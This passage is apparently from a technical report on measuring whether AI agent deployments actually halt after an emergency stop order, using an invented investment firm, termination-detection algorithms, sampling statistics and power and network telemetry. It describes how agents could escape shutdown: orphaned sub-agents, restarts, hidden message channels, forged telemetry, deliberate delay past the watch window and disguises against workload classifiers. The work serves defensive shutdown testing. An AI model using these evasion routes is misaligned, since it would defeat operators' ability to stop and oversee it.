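The formula assumes that the stopping effort grows with the number of tasks. This is plausible for an automatic order but not for people ending tasks by hand. If staff can end ten tasks a minute and *a* is 0.2, the number of running tasks will fall if it starts below 50 and rise if it starts above 50.

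*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) analyses the same problem generation by generation. Each agent makes a fixed number of attempts to start another agent, and a control approves a share of them. The population is contained only if fewer than one attempt per agent succeeds on average. With four attempts each, the control has to approve fewer than 25%, so refusing 70% of requests would not be enough. In the paper's simulations, an average of two successful starts per agent led to 100,000 agents in 90% of trials. A cap of 4,096 total activations contained the population in every trial, which suggests that a hard limit on the total is a safer control than reviewing requests one at a time.

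With three successful starts per agent, the typical escape reached 100,000 agents in 11 generations. The time required varies by system. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a design for agents that write software, estimates 2–5 seconds to start a sub-agent. If each agent started its three sub-agents one after another, 11 generations would take roughly one to three minutes. Most deployments would run out of computing capacity or money before reaching that size, but a stop order that takes three minutes to arrive could still be too late.

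*AgentSpawn* also proposes limiting the chain to three levels (parent, child and grandchild) and each child to 30 minutes. Together, these limits stop all orphans within an hour, provided that the limits work and nothing restarts the orphans. If a stop order ends only the parent, a child that has just started can run for 30 minutes and, in its final second, start a grandchild that can run for another 30.

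### Why an idle system may still be working

Suppose a tester at the invented firm checks the news agent at 10:00:00 and the filings agent at 10:00:05, and finds each idle when checked. If the filings agent sent the news agent an instruction at 10:00:03, both observations are correct but the work continues. Checking both agents at the same instant would not solve the problem, because the instruction might be in transit or waiting in a queue.

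In computer science, detecting a full halt is called termination detection. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) defines termination as the state in which every node (a machine or program taking part in the work) is passive and no messages are in transit.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) found one of the first solutions, which they published in 1980. Each node must send a signal back for every message it receives. It counts the signals it has yet to send (*C*) and the signals it is still waiting for (*D*). An inactive node with both counts at zero joins the work when a message arrives. It must answer that first message last, and only when it has finished its own work and *D* is zero.

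Here is how this would work for a report at the invented firm:

1. The program that submits the analyst's request messages the orchestrator. This program is the starter, and its *D* is now 1.
2. The orchestrator messages the news agent and the filings agent. It owes the starter one signal and is waiting for two.
3. The news agent sends its findings to the orchestrator. The orchestrator is already part of the work, so it can return a signal for this message at once. The news agent then answers the message that woke it and drops out, which leaves the orchestrator waiting for one signal.
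4. The filings agent sends the news agent a further instruction and goes idle. While the instruction is in transit, every program looks idle. But the filings agent's *D* is 1, so it may not answer the orchestrator, and the orchestrator may not answer the starter.
5. The instruction arrives and wakes the news agent, which carries it out and returns a signal to the filings agent. The filings agent can now answer the orchestrator, and the orchestrator can answer the starter.
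6. The starter's *D* falls to zero, and it declares the work finished.

The method works because the messages that woke each active node form a tree with the starter at its root. A node cannot leave the tree while any message it sent is still unanswered. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the work has ended by the time the starter's count returns to zero, and that the count returns to zero within a bounded number of steps after the work ends.

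The proofs depend on assumptions that AI deployments often break. One is that a single starter acts once, but at the invented firm, hundreds of analysts and schedules start work all day. This problem is fairly easy to fix by running a separate count for each job or using a later algorithm that allows many starters.

A harder assumption to repair is that an inactive node wakes only when it receives a message. A scheduled job wakes at a set time, and the watching program that Lu describes wakes when an agent's regular message fails to arrive. Neither trigger would appear in any count, so the starter could declare the work finished a minute before it began again.

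The nodes also have to send a signal for every message, so the operator must know every channel they use. OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another through the names of folders in a software store. No signal would have come back for those notes, so the counts would have missed them. An agent could also hide its work by returning its signals early.

The biggest difficulty is that a shutdown ends tasks by force. The algorithm treats a task killed by the operator as a node that crashed before returning its signals. The tasks that messaged it keep waiting, and the starter never declares the work finished, even if everything has stopped. This error is safer than announcing a halt too early, but it makes the original algorithm poorly suited to an emergency stop.

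Fokkink and colleagues review termination-detection methods that tolerate crashes. One adaptation of Dijkstra and Scholten's method has every surviving node contact the starting node after a crash, which creates a bottleneck. A later adaptation avoids the bottleneck but may fail if two nodes crash at the same time, and it doesn't work if the starting node crashes. Neither seems suitable for a system-wide stop, which is meant to crash everything at once.

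Their own algorithm handles any number of simultaneous crashes. It builds on one by Safra, in which a token visits every node and adds up the messages sent minus those received. Only idle nodes pass the token on. If the total isn't zero, or a message may have made the count wrong during the trip, the token goes round again. The new version keeps a separate count for each node so it can discard the counts of crashed nodes.

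Two of its requirements are useful to shutdown testers even if they never run the algorithm. First, surviving nodes must ignore messages from a node they know has crashed. At the invented firm, workers should therefore throw away queued items from tasks that the stop order has killed. Second, the system must detect every crash without mistaking a slow node for a dead one. Fokkink and colleagues note that this is possible if network delay, processing time and clock drift have known limits. Without those limits, a tester who gets no answer from a task cannot tell whether it has stopped or is just slow.

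The algorithm also assumes that a crashed node never comes back. Cloud platforms often restart failed programs automatically, so the firm has to switch off this feature before its testers can treat a killed task as gone.

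## Measuring the share of listed tasks that stopped

The known-stop fraction is the share of listed tasks confirmed as stopped. At the invented investment firm, it was 85% after one minute, 98.5% after ten minutes and 99.9% after an hour. It is the easiest of the five measures to calculate because the firm knows how many tasks are listed, but several common mistakes make it too high.

### Keeping the total fixed

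The frozen registry, the copy that testers save at the moment of the shutdown order, should include each task's type, machine, credentials, start time and parent (the task that started it). A live list is unreliable partly because stop commands can edit it. This can happen in Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many machines in units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, an ordinary deletion signals a pod's programs to end, allows them 30 seconds by default, kills any that remain and then removes the pod from the central list. A forced deletion removes the pod from the list immediately, without waiting for the machine to confirm that anything has ended. Kubernetes' *kubectl delete* warns that the programs may keep running, possibly alongside a replacement with the same name on another machine. A tester who counted only the pods on the live list would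 miss any programs still running from deleted pods.

The total should include only tasks that were running when the operator gave the order, because out-of-date entries also inflate the result. If the invented firm's registry held another 500 tasks that had ended the day before, and the testers counted them as stopped, the one-minute result would rise from 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) to 2,200 of 2,500 (88%). Shortly before the order, the testers therefore need to check that the listed tasks are running.

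Some tasks would have finished without the stop order. If half of the firm's tasks normally end within ten minutes, about 1,000 of the 1,970 tasks that had stopped by the ten-minute check would have ended anyway. The known-stop fraction would still be correct, but a manager could easily give the stop order too much credit. The firm can measure the share of tasks that end during ten minutes of an ordinary day and report it next to the drill's result.

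### Acknowledged, blocked or stopped

An acknowledgement means only that some software has accepted the order. For example, Microsoft's *IDurableOrchestrationClient.TerminateAsync(String, String) Method* describes a command for ending an orchestration, a program that coordinates other programs. The command completes once the order is queued, and the orchestration ends some time later. Any activities or other orchestrations it started keep running.

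Blocking an agent's access achieves more but can take a while to work. Okta, which sells login-management software, tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises its access. After that, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes Agent Kill Switch, a feature of a commercial product. Agents reach their models through intermediary programs called model proxies. When monitoring flags an agent, a staff member reviews its activity and can quarantine the agent. The product then rejects the agent's identity at each proxy where staff have installed the kill-switch policy, and logs the agent's identifier, the time and who ordered the quarantine.

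A tester therefore gets an acknowledgement and a block on access to models. MuleSoft says that quarantine "stops the agent from acting", but describes no check that the agent's process has ended, its queue is empty or its other credentials have stopped working. The price script at the invented firm could keep running during quarantine. In its launch post, MuleSoft claims that quarantine blocks traffic at every model proxy simultaneously and makes automatic retries useless. The documentation describes narrower coverage, because staff have to install the policy on each proxy separately and register each agent they want to monitor. Staff can reverse a quarantine after a false alarm, but if it preserves the agent's exact state, as MuleSoft claims in the launch post, it is closer to a pause than a stop.

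The invented firm's results one minute after the order show how much the choice of evidence matters:

| Evidence | Tasks | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software acknowledged the order | 2,000 | 100% |
| The task's credentials no longer work | 1,900 | 95% |
| Testers confirmed all four conditions for a stop | 1,700 | 85% |

Only the last row is the known-stop fraction.

The confirmation should come from a source that the stop controller (the software that carries out the order) does not run. If the controller's list of machines leaves one out, the controller will neither stop the tasks there nor report them as running. Lu wants an independent verifier for the same reason. Testers can read each machine's own list of processes, look in the queues, try the credentials and check the job schedule. For the 150 tasks at the outside model provider, the invented firm has to rely on the provider's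 logs, so it should report those tasks separately, as stopped according to the provider.

The controller's status reports can be wrong even when the software works as designed. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* explains that when machines lose contact with the control software, their pods keep running because no order to remove them can arrive. If fewer than 55% of the machines in a zone are unreachable, the control software waits 5 minutes and 40 seconds, then shows their pods as "Terminating" and starts replacements elsewhere, so one listed task can become two running ones. If operators cut networks in an emergency and separate machines from the stop controller, the tasks on those machines may also keep running because the stop order can't reach them.

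### Orphans and restarts

Thirty listed tasks were still running at the invented firm's ten-minute check. Of these, 14 were orphans, 9 had stopped after the one-minute check and started again, and 7 had never stopped. The firm reports these counts separately because each group needs a different repair.

Orphans often result from a setting that somebody chose. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* sets what happens to a child workflow (a multi-step program that another one started) when its parent closes. By default, Temporal ends the child, but it can instead send a cancellation request or leave the child running. Kubernetes also deletes dependent programs by default, but has an "orphan" option that leaves them in place. Testers can find many likely orphans before a drill by searching for such settings.

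To count orphans afterwards, testers check whether the parent of each task still running has stopped. This requires identifiers that stay the same when a task changes state. *Prime Agent* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps fixed identifiers for each session and its parent. It needs them because sessions continue after the user disconnects. The software can also unload a session and later recover it from saved state, with messages still in its queue. A tester who looked only for active sessions would wrongly count an unloaded one as stopped.

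Restarts are easy to miss if testers rely on names. Kubernetes can restart all the programs in a pod while keeping the pod's identifier and network address, so testers also need start times. If a replacement has a new identifier, it looks like an unlisted task unless testers connect it to the old one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, separates an agent's lasting identity from each running instance, and Reid and colleagues also recommend identifiers for individual instances. With identifiers for both the agent and the instance, the firm can count how many listed tasks restarted and how often. In *AOS*, a restarted agent keeps its authority, so stopping the instance is not enough if the identity still has permission to act.

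If a replacement takes over a listed task's work, that task no longer counts as stopped, so the known-stop fraction can fall between checks.

The testers also have to wait long enough for a restart to happen. When a program keeps failing, Kubernetes by default waits 10 seconds before restarting it, then doubles the delay each time, up to five minutes. Testers who check during one of these delays will see nothing running, so they should check again after more than five minutes. Agent software may also retry failed work. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that use small models, retries failed sub-agents up to twice by default, and might treat a sub-agent killed by the stop order as a failed one. Diagrid's *How do I safely terminate a misbehaving production AI agent?* warns that a manual stop on its platform does not override the safeguards for work in progress. Such safeguards, which are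 useful in a crash, may bring back work that the operator wants to end.

### Three controls that make orphans easier to measure

Besides recursive shutdown and time limits, Reid and colleagues propose caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use, to limit the consequences if orphans keep running. They don't report how well the three controls work, but each gives testers something specific to measure.

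Testers can measure recursive shutdown by stopping an orchestrator and recording what share of its descendants stop at each level. A single percentage for all levels would hide where the signal is getting lost. For example, if all of the orchestrator's sub-agents stop but only 80% of their own sub-agents do, the signal is getting lost between those two levels.

If tasks have limited lifespans, testers can compare each running task's age with its limit. Any task older than its limit shows that the control failed, even if nobody can tell which agent started it. The limit has to be in units of time. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a multi-agent research system, has a time budget for each question and a limit of 200 turns per sub-agent. The turn limit alone would not set a deadline, because a sub-agent could spend hours waiting for a slow tool within one turn.

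A cap on sub-agents per orchestrator limits how many there can be in total, including unlisted ones. *ArcticSwarm* allows an orchestrator 16 sub-agents over its lifetime, so if the invented firm ran 50 such orchestrators, they could have started at most 800 sub-agents. If testers counted more than 800, either the cap had failed or they had miscounted.

Testers need to know what a cap covers. *EffGen* allows five sub-agents at once and three levels of nesting by default. If the cap of five applies to all levels combined, at most five sub-agents can be left running. If each agent can have five of its own, three levels could contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. A cap on how many run at once also doesn't limit the total over time, since a new sub-agent can start whenever an old one ends.

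### Which tasks are left

After an hour, 1,998 of the invented firm's 2,000 listed tasks had stopped, but the share that stopped varied by level of access. These figures are also invented.

| Highest level of access | Listed | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 1,400 | 1,400 | 100% |
| Change internal records | 560 | 560 | 100% |
| Trade or send money | 36 | 35 | 97% |
| Create credentials | 4 | 3 | 75% |

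The two remaining tasks have some of the widest permissions in the firm. The one that can create credentials may be able to restore access for tasks the firm has already cut off, which could undo much of the halt. The firm would be better off with 50 file readers still running than with this one task, although its score would then be 97.5%. The drill would have failed under a separate pass mark of 100% for tasks that can trade, send money or create credentials.

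Tasks should be split by what each can do, which may be more than its job requires. In *EffGen*, sub-agents inherit their parent's tools by default, so a helper that only formats tables could have the same access as the agent that launched it. Shared credentials have a similar effect.

Splitting the share by task type helps to find the cause of a failure. Suppose 200 of the invented firm's listed tasks were sub-agents, and the 14 orphans were the only sub-agents still running at the ten-minute check. Then 93% of sub-agents had stopped, compared with 99.1% of all other tasks. The engineers should probably start by checking how parents pass on the stop signal.

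### Checking a random sample

Confirming all four conditions for 2,000 tasks can take a lot of work, especially if some of it is manual. Suppose the testers instead check 300 tasks at random and find none running. They should draw the sample from the frozen registry after the shutdown order, so that nobody can give those tasks special attention.

Some of the other 1,700 tasks may still be running. Let *p* be the share of all listed tasks that are. A randomly chosen task has stopped with probability 1 − *p*, so if the checks are independent, *n* of them all find stopped tasks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

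(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 300 tasks, the bound is 1%, or 20 of the 2,000.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For 300 tasks, it gives 0.99%, almost the same as the 1% from the rule of three. For 10 tasks, the exact bound is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%. In Carter and Woolson's example, if none of seven patients loses their hearing, a researcher can say with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

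Both formulas assume that the sample comes from an infinite number of tasks. The invented firm has only 2,000, and the testers checked 15% of them. Accounting for this lowers the bound from 20 running tasks to 18.

A random sample is quite likely to miss running tasks when there are only a few. At the invented firm, where two tasks were still running after an hour, a sample of 300 would miss both about 72% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a single running task, the testers would need to check 1,900 of the 2,000. Sampling is reasonable for tasks that can only read files, but the firm should check all 40 that can trade, send money or create credentials.

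If the sample contains one running task, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 31 tasks. The testers then know that the halt is incomplete, and they should probably look for other running tasks rather than refine the estimate.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was before relying on a count of zero. The same applies to shutdown tests. If the testers' checks recognise only 80% of running tasks, perhaps because they often miss scheduled jobs, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8), which allows for up to 25 running tasks.

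### When failures share a machine

Carter and Woolson assume the patients are independent, but tasks on the same host (the machine they run on) are often not independent of each other. When a host loses its connection to the control software, as in the case AWS describes, every task on it may keep running.

This matters most if the testers choose hosts rather than tasks, which is tempting when logging in to each machine takes most of the effort. Suppose the invented firm's 2,000 tasks run on 100 hosts, with 20 tasks on each. The testers pick 15 hosts at random, check every task on them and find none running. They have again checked 300 tasks but learned less than before, because the results from tasks on the same host partly overlap.

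Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks checked per host and *ρ* is the within-host correlation. The correlation is 0 if tasks on the same host stop independently of each other, and 1 if they always all stop or all keep running. With 20 tasks per host and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 300 by 6.7 gives an effective sample of about 45, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 6.5%.

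| Within-host correlation | Effective sample | 95% upper bound | Running tasks, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% | 57 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.5% | 129 |
| 1 | 15 | 18% | 362 |

These bounds are approximate, because the correlation alone doesn't determine how often a host has no failures. The beta-binomial, a common model of clustered failures, gives about 3.4% for a correlation of 0.3. The 6.5% is therefore on the cautious side, but even 3.4% is more than three times the figure from the rule of three.

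If no task in the sample failed, the testers can't tell which row of the table applies. They would estimate the correlation by comparing how often two tasks on the same host both fail with how often two tasks on different hosts do. With no failures, both rates are zero, which is consistent with any correlation. The firm has to estimate the correlation from earlier drills or outages in which some tasks did fail, or report the bound for several values.

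The firm can also spread its checks over more hosts. If the testers draw 300 tasks at random from the whole registry, the limit of 18 running tasks holds for that drill however the failures cluster, because every set of 300 tasks is equally likely to be the sample. Checking three tasks on each of the 100 hosts would guarantee that they notice any host on which everything is still running. The correlation still matters for predicting how other hosts would behave, but much less. With three tasks per host and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample is about 188 and the bound is about 1.6%.

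## Measuring leftover computing and network activity

Testers can measure residual activity after the stop order without knowing which tasks are running, so gaps in the registry affect this measurement less than they affect the known-stop fraction. An unexpected login, for example, shows that something is still active even if nobody can identify the task, and it can later help testers find that task. A result showing no activity is harder to interpret because every instrument misses activity below some level.

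### What each signal shows

Most heavy AI computation runs on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The hypothetical investment firm can read some signals from its accelerators and others from the systems around them.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | Source outside the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator power | Heavy computing | Work on ordinary processors or at other companies | External power meter |
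| Accelerator utilisation | How busy the chip is | Bursts between readings | None |
| Memory use | A program or model is loaded | Whether it is doing anything | None |
| Requests to model servers | Agents asking for output | Scripts that need no model | The model server's logs |
| Network connections | Contact with other machines | Work inside one machine | Network switch or tap |
| Queue length | Work waiting to start | Work already under way, scheduled jobs | The queue server |
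| Storage writes | Results or logs being saved | Work that only reads or sends | The storage server |
| Credential use | Logins and access to tools | Work that needs no login | The login service's logs |

A GPU's power draw often doesn't match its utilisation. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. An Nvidia L40S GPU drew about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts after the program ended. In a separate experiment, power stayed high through 2,048 seconds of inactivity. A high reading half an hour after the stop order may therefore come from an inactive program. That program still fails the checklist for a stopped task, but is a smaller problem than a running training job.

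Low utilisation doesn't prove that a task has stopped. Lei and colleagues counted a GPU as inactive if its computing and memory activity stayed below 5%, and its communication below 1 gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds. A program was still loaded when each inactive period began, yet half of the periods lasted 9 seconds or more, and 1% lasted about 14 minutes or more.

Power draw is also a poor guide to what is in a GPU's memory. Vadari (2026) found in *The Model Parking Tax* that opening a program on a GPU added 26 to 66 watts, depending on the type of GPU, but filling the GPU's memory then changed the power draw by less than 1 watt. Testers have to read the memory counter to tell whether a model is still loaded.

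The memory counter can't be trusted if the machine reporting it is compromised, because software on that machine could invent readings or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant ways to read these counters do not exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead proposes giving the GPU memory-heavy problems at random moments and timing its answers, but the problems still run on the suspect hardware.

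Most of this research assumes a dishonest owner is hiding work from an inspector. The invented firm wants accurate readings from its own machines, so it can install any instruments it likes, but an agent with administrator access could falsify the readings just as a dishonest owner could. The firm should therefore take at least one reading from outside the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends combining independent signals, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

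*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps on every network link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps keep only hashes, short codes calculated from the data, so the content stays private. They would miss traffic that never leaves the building.

### Recording a baseline

To tell leftover AI work from ordinary background activity, testers need to:

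1. Record every signal while no AI work is running.
2. List the activity they will permit after the stop order, such as logging and copying evidence, and record that too.
3. Set an alarm threshold from the variation in these recordings.
4. Calculate the smallest amount of activity that would reliably trigger the alarm, and report it with the result.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a similar procedure on one GPU. A probe around the power cable recorded the current while the GPU ran permitted work (idling and serving a model). Kimpson fitted a statistical model to these recordings alone and set it to flag anything unlike them. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

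The first step is difficult because the testers must be sure that no AI work is running when they record the baseline. Kimpson showed that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the threshold cut detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero, with no extra false alarms. In a shutdown test, an unlisted task that was running during the baseline could go undetected in the same way. The invented firm can reduce this risk by recording the baseline on freshly rebuilt machines, before anyone installs AI software on them.

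A baseline also needs more than one session. One built from about four minutes of a single recording flagged 11% of the rest of that recording, but 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The baseline must include every permitted activity. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary computing that was missing from its baseline, so a tester who forgot to record evidence copying might mistake that copying for a task that survived the shutdown.

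Testers need a long baseline to show that false alarms are rare. Kimpson saw none in 0.475 hours of serving a model, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still 3/0.475, or about 6.3 per hour. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once a day, the invented firm would need about three days of baseline without one.

Checking activity against a list of what is permitted can be much more sensitive than measuring the total. Suppose the invented firm's machines make an average of 40 outgoing connections every ten minutes with no AI running, at random times. An alarm set to go off at more than 51 connections would be triggered falsely in about 4% of ten-minute periods. A leftover task would have to make about 25 extra connections in ten minutes to have a 95% chance of triggering it. But if the firm lists the 12 addresses that its logging and backup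 software contacts, and sets the alarm to go off for any other address, a single connection to a model provider would trigger it.

Testers should also run a known AI task during the watch, about as small as the smallest one they say they can detect, and check that the alarm goes off. A large task is a poor check because Kimpson's contaminated threshold still caught over 99% of undisguised training but missed every sample of the hidden run.

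### The smallest activity a power meter can detect

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 accelerators, far more than the investment firm has. Each draws 100 watts when idle, so together they draw 1 megawatt when the site is idle. An accelerator draws 600 watts more when working, and the site meter's readings have a standard error of 5 kilowatts.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold 1.645 standard errors above the baseline gives 5% false alarms. That is 8.2 kilowatts, or about 14 working accelerators. But with exactly 14 at work, the meter would miss them nearly half the time, because its error is as likely to lower the reading as to raise it. To miss only 5%, the extra power has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

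smallest detectable number = (1.645 + 1.645) × 5,000 / 600 ≈ 27.4

The site meter therefore cannot reliably detect fewer than about 28 working accelerators, assuming the baseline is exact. If the baseline were a single reading with the same error, the threshold would rise to 39.

Published measurements of the H100, a common Nvidia accelerator, give similar results. Vadari measured 71.8 watts with no program loaded and 121.7 watts with a program loaded but inactive. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 695 watts under a heavy benchmark. An H100 under that load therefore draws 573 to 623 watts more than an idle one, and the smallest detectable number of working accelerators is between 27 and 29. Lighter work is much harder to detect, since about 165 accelerators would have to be working if each drew only 100 extra watts.

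The difference in power use between accelerators with and without a program loaded could cause a much larger error. Suppose the testers record their baseline with an inactive program on every H100, and the stop order then removes those programs. Removing them lowers the site's power by 499 kilowatts, so about 800 accelerators could be running at full load while the meter still showed the baseline figure. Testers therefore need separate baselines for accelerators with and without a program loaded.

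They also need to wait for the chips' power draw to settle. Kimpson and colleagues found that the idle power of an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, ranged from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Across 10,000 accelerators, that difference would be 333 kilowatts, about 20 times the smallest amount the invented meter can detect.

Averaging can help if the meter's errors are random. A hundred independent readings would cut the standard error to 0.5 kilowatts and the smallest detectable number to three. Subtracting the baseline removes a constant calibration error. Neither method removes slow drift, so testers should take another baseline soon after the test if they can.

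Readings from individual accelerators are far more sensitive. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) puts the error of Nvidia's power readings at about 5%, or less than 4 watts on an idle H100. However, 10,000 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce about 500 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold, about 4.4 standard deviations above the baseline. Unloaded H100s in Vadari's data had a standard deviation of 7.9 watts. If that variation is roughly normal, an increase of about 48 watts on one accelerator would be detectable, which is just enough to notice that somebody has loaded a program.

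Those readings come from the machine itself, so they are also the easiest to forge. Rack meters are a good compromise. A meter on a rack of 32 idle accelerators, with the same 0.5% error as the site meter, would have a standard error of 16 watts. A single accelerator drawing an extra 600 watts would be obvious, and no software on the machines could alter the reading.

Even a perfect accelerator reading would miss work on ordinary processors. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) measured two servers without GPUs, which drew 106 and 209 watts more at full load than when idle. The hypothetical site meter would need 79 to 156 such servers running at full load to raise a reliable alarm, so it could not detect a script that downloads share prices.

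### How long to watch

Some tasks are active only occasionally. Suppose a leftover task contacts the network at random, on average once every *m* hours. The chance of at least one contact in *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

Setting this to 95% gives *T* = *m* ln 20, or about 3*m*. A task that makes contact on average once every six hours must therefore be watched for about 18 hours. In the invented firm's 60-minute test, the chance of detecting it would be 15%.

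Testers need to watch longer if there are several such tasks or if the instruments miss some contacts. For a 95% chance of seeing all of ten independent tasks, they would need about 32 hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that log random samples of the data. If a tap caught only one contact in ten, testers would need to watch for a single task for 180 hours, or seven and a half days, instead of 18 hours.

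For scheduled contacts, the watch has to cover the longest interval in use. A six-hour watch will catch a task that makes contact exactly every six hours, but an 18-hour watch that starts on Friday evening will miss a task that runs every Monday morning. For monthly jobs, it is more practical to search the schedules.

Malicious software often contacts its controller at regular intervals, with some random variation, known as jitter, to avoid detection. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) describes RITA, a tool that scores how regularly each pair of machines makes contact. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) says that jitter weakens the pattern without removing it, and recommends examining the whole distribution of gaps between contacts. Jitter matters less after a full stop order, because any contact not on the permitted list is suspicious, regular or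 not. Testers would still have to watch slightly longer to allow for it, for example 6.6 hours instead of six for a program with a six-hour interval and 10% jitter.

Deliberate delay is a much bigger problem. If a task has access to the monitoring period's end time and can stay inactive past it, no length of monitoring gives a 95% chance of detecting it. The invented firm can keep the end time secret and leave some monitoring on permanently. It can also revoke the task's credentials and set an alarm for failed logins, so that a login attempt a month later fails and alerts somebody. Even if the network is quiet, the firm still needs to complete the checklist for a stopped task.

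### Recognising disguised work

A shutdown tester usually only needs to tell AI work from an idle machine. Most research on detecting workloads tackles the harder problem of telling forbidden training from permitted use of a model, often when someone is trying to disguise the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that telling the two apart from power readings alone would probably be difficult. Later results are better than that judgment suggests, although disguise still works in some cases.

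In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of GPU. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and 3.06% false positives. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. In the last round, the person hiding the training could inspect the previous classifier. One disguise was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that the training filled less than half of either. The updated classifier caught 43–87% of cases when a disguise of this kind was new to it.

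A false-positive rate of 3% is low for one GPU, but it would mean that about 300 of the 10,000 accelerators in the invented data centre were wrongly flagged at any time. The rate for idle machines may well be lower, since most of the non-training work in the study was more like training than idling is. Testers could also reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags close together, as Kimpson does by requiring three flags in five consecutive measurement windows.

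Gargiulo and Kulp measured power use with a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, instead of relying on the machine's own counters. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, they distinguished training, model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates with ordinary model use. A classifier trained on other disguises detected it 48–88% of the time, and adding a check for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

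A site meter can also detect large training runs if it samples fast enough. During these runs, many accelerators compute together and then exchange results, which makes the site's power rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid runs in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of disguised runs. These results all come from simulated power data, and the method wouldn't detect an agent whose power use lacks this rhythm.

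*LLMPrism* (2025) identifies training jobs from about a minute of network traffic records, because the GPUs in one job communicate only with each other. It relies on traffic between machines, so it would not detect a job that runs within a single machine.

Covert computing should be harder to disguise after a stop order, when there is little permitted work to mask it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much covert work an A100 could do without a perfect power meter detecting it. In the worst case, it was 116% of the GPU's capacity for the declared type of arithmetic, which is possible because the covert work can use a faster type. With no permitted work, their formula and measurements give about 26%. This figure comes entirely from a 41-watt uncertainty about idle power and assumes that the covert work uses the arithmetic that takes the least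 energy per operation. A tester who knows the GPU's idle power more precisely can reduce it further.

### Agents that use another company's models

Many agents leave little trace in local computing signals because the heavy computation happens on a model provider's servers. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) leaves GPU use out of its measurements because customers cannot see it on those servers. The local software mostly waits, and the web-search agents in the study spent an average of only 10.5% of their time running local tools.

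*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents whose model ran in the cloud. On a machine with 24 processor cores, an agent used an average of 13.2% of one core, or about 0.5% of the machine's computing capacity. Its basic software took up about 185 megabytes of memory, and memory use rose for a second or two at a time when it ran a tool. A tester looking at a graph of processor use could easily mistake such an agent for background noise.

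Network connections are more revealing, even when the traffic is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) calculates 176 statistics from the size, timing and direction of data packets to identify the model that produced them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites 97.7% accuracy for identifying models this way. Identifying the agent was less reliable, with a score of 0.866 out of 1. Neither method can tell which program or user was responsible, and both need training data for each provider or agent.

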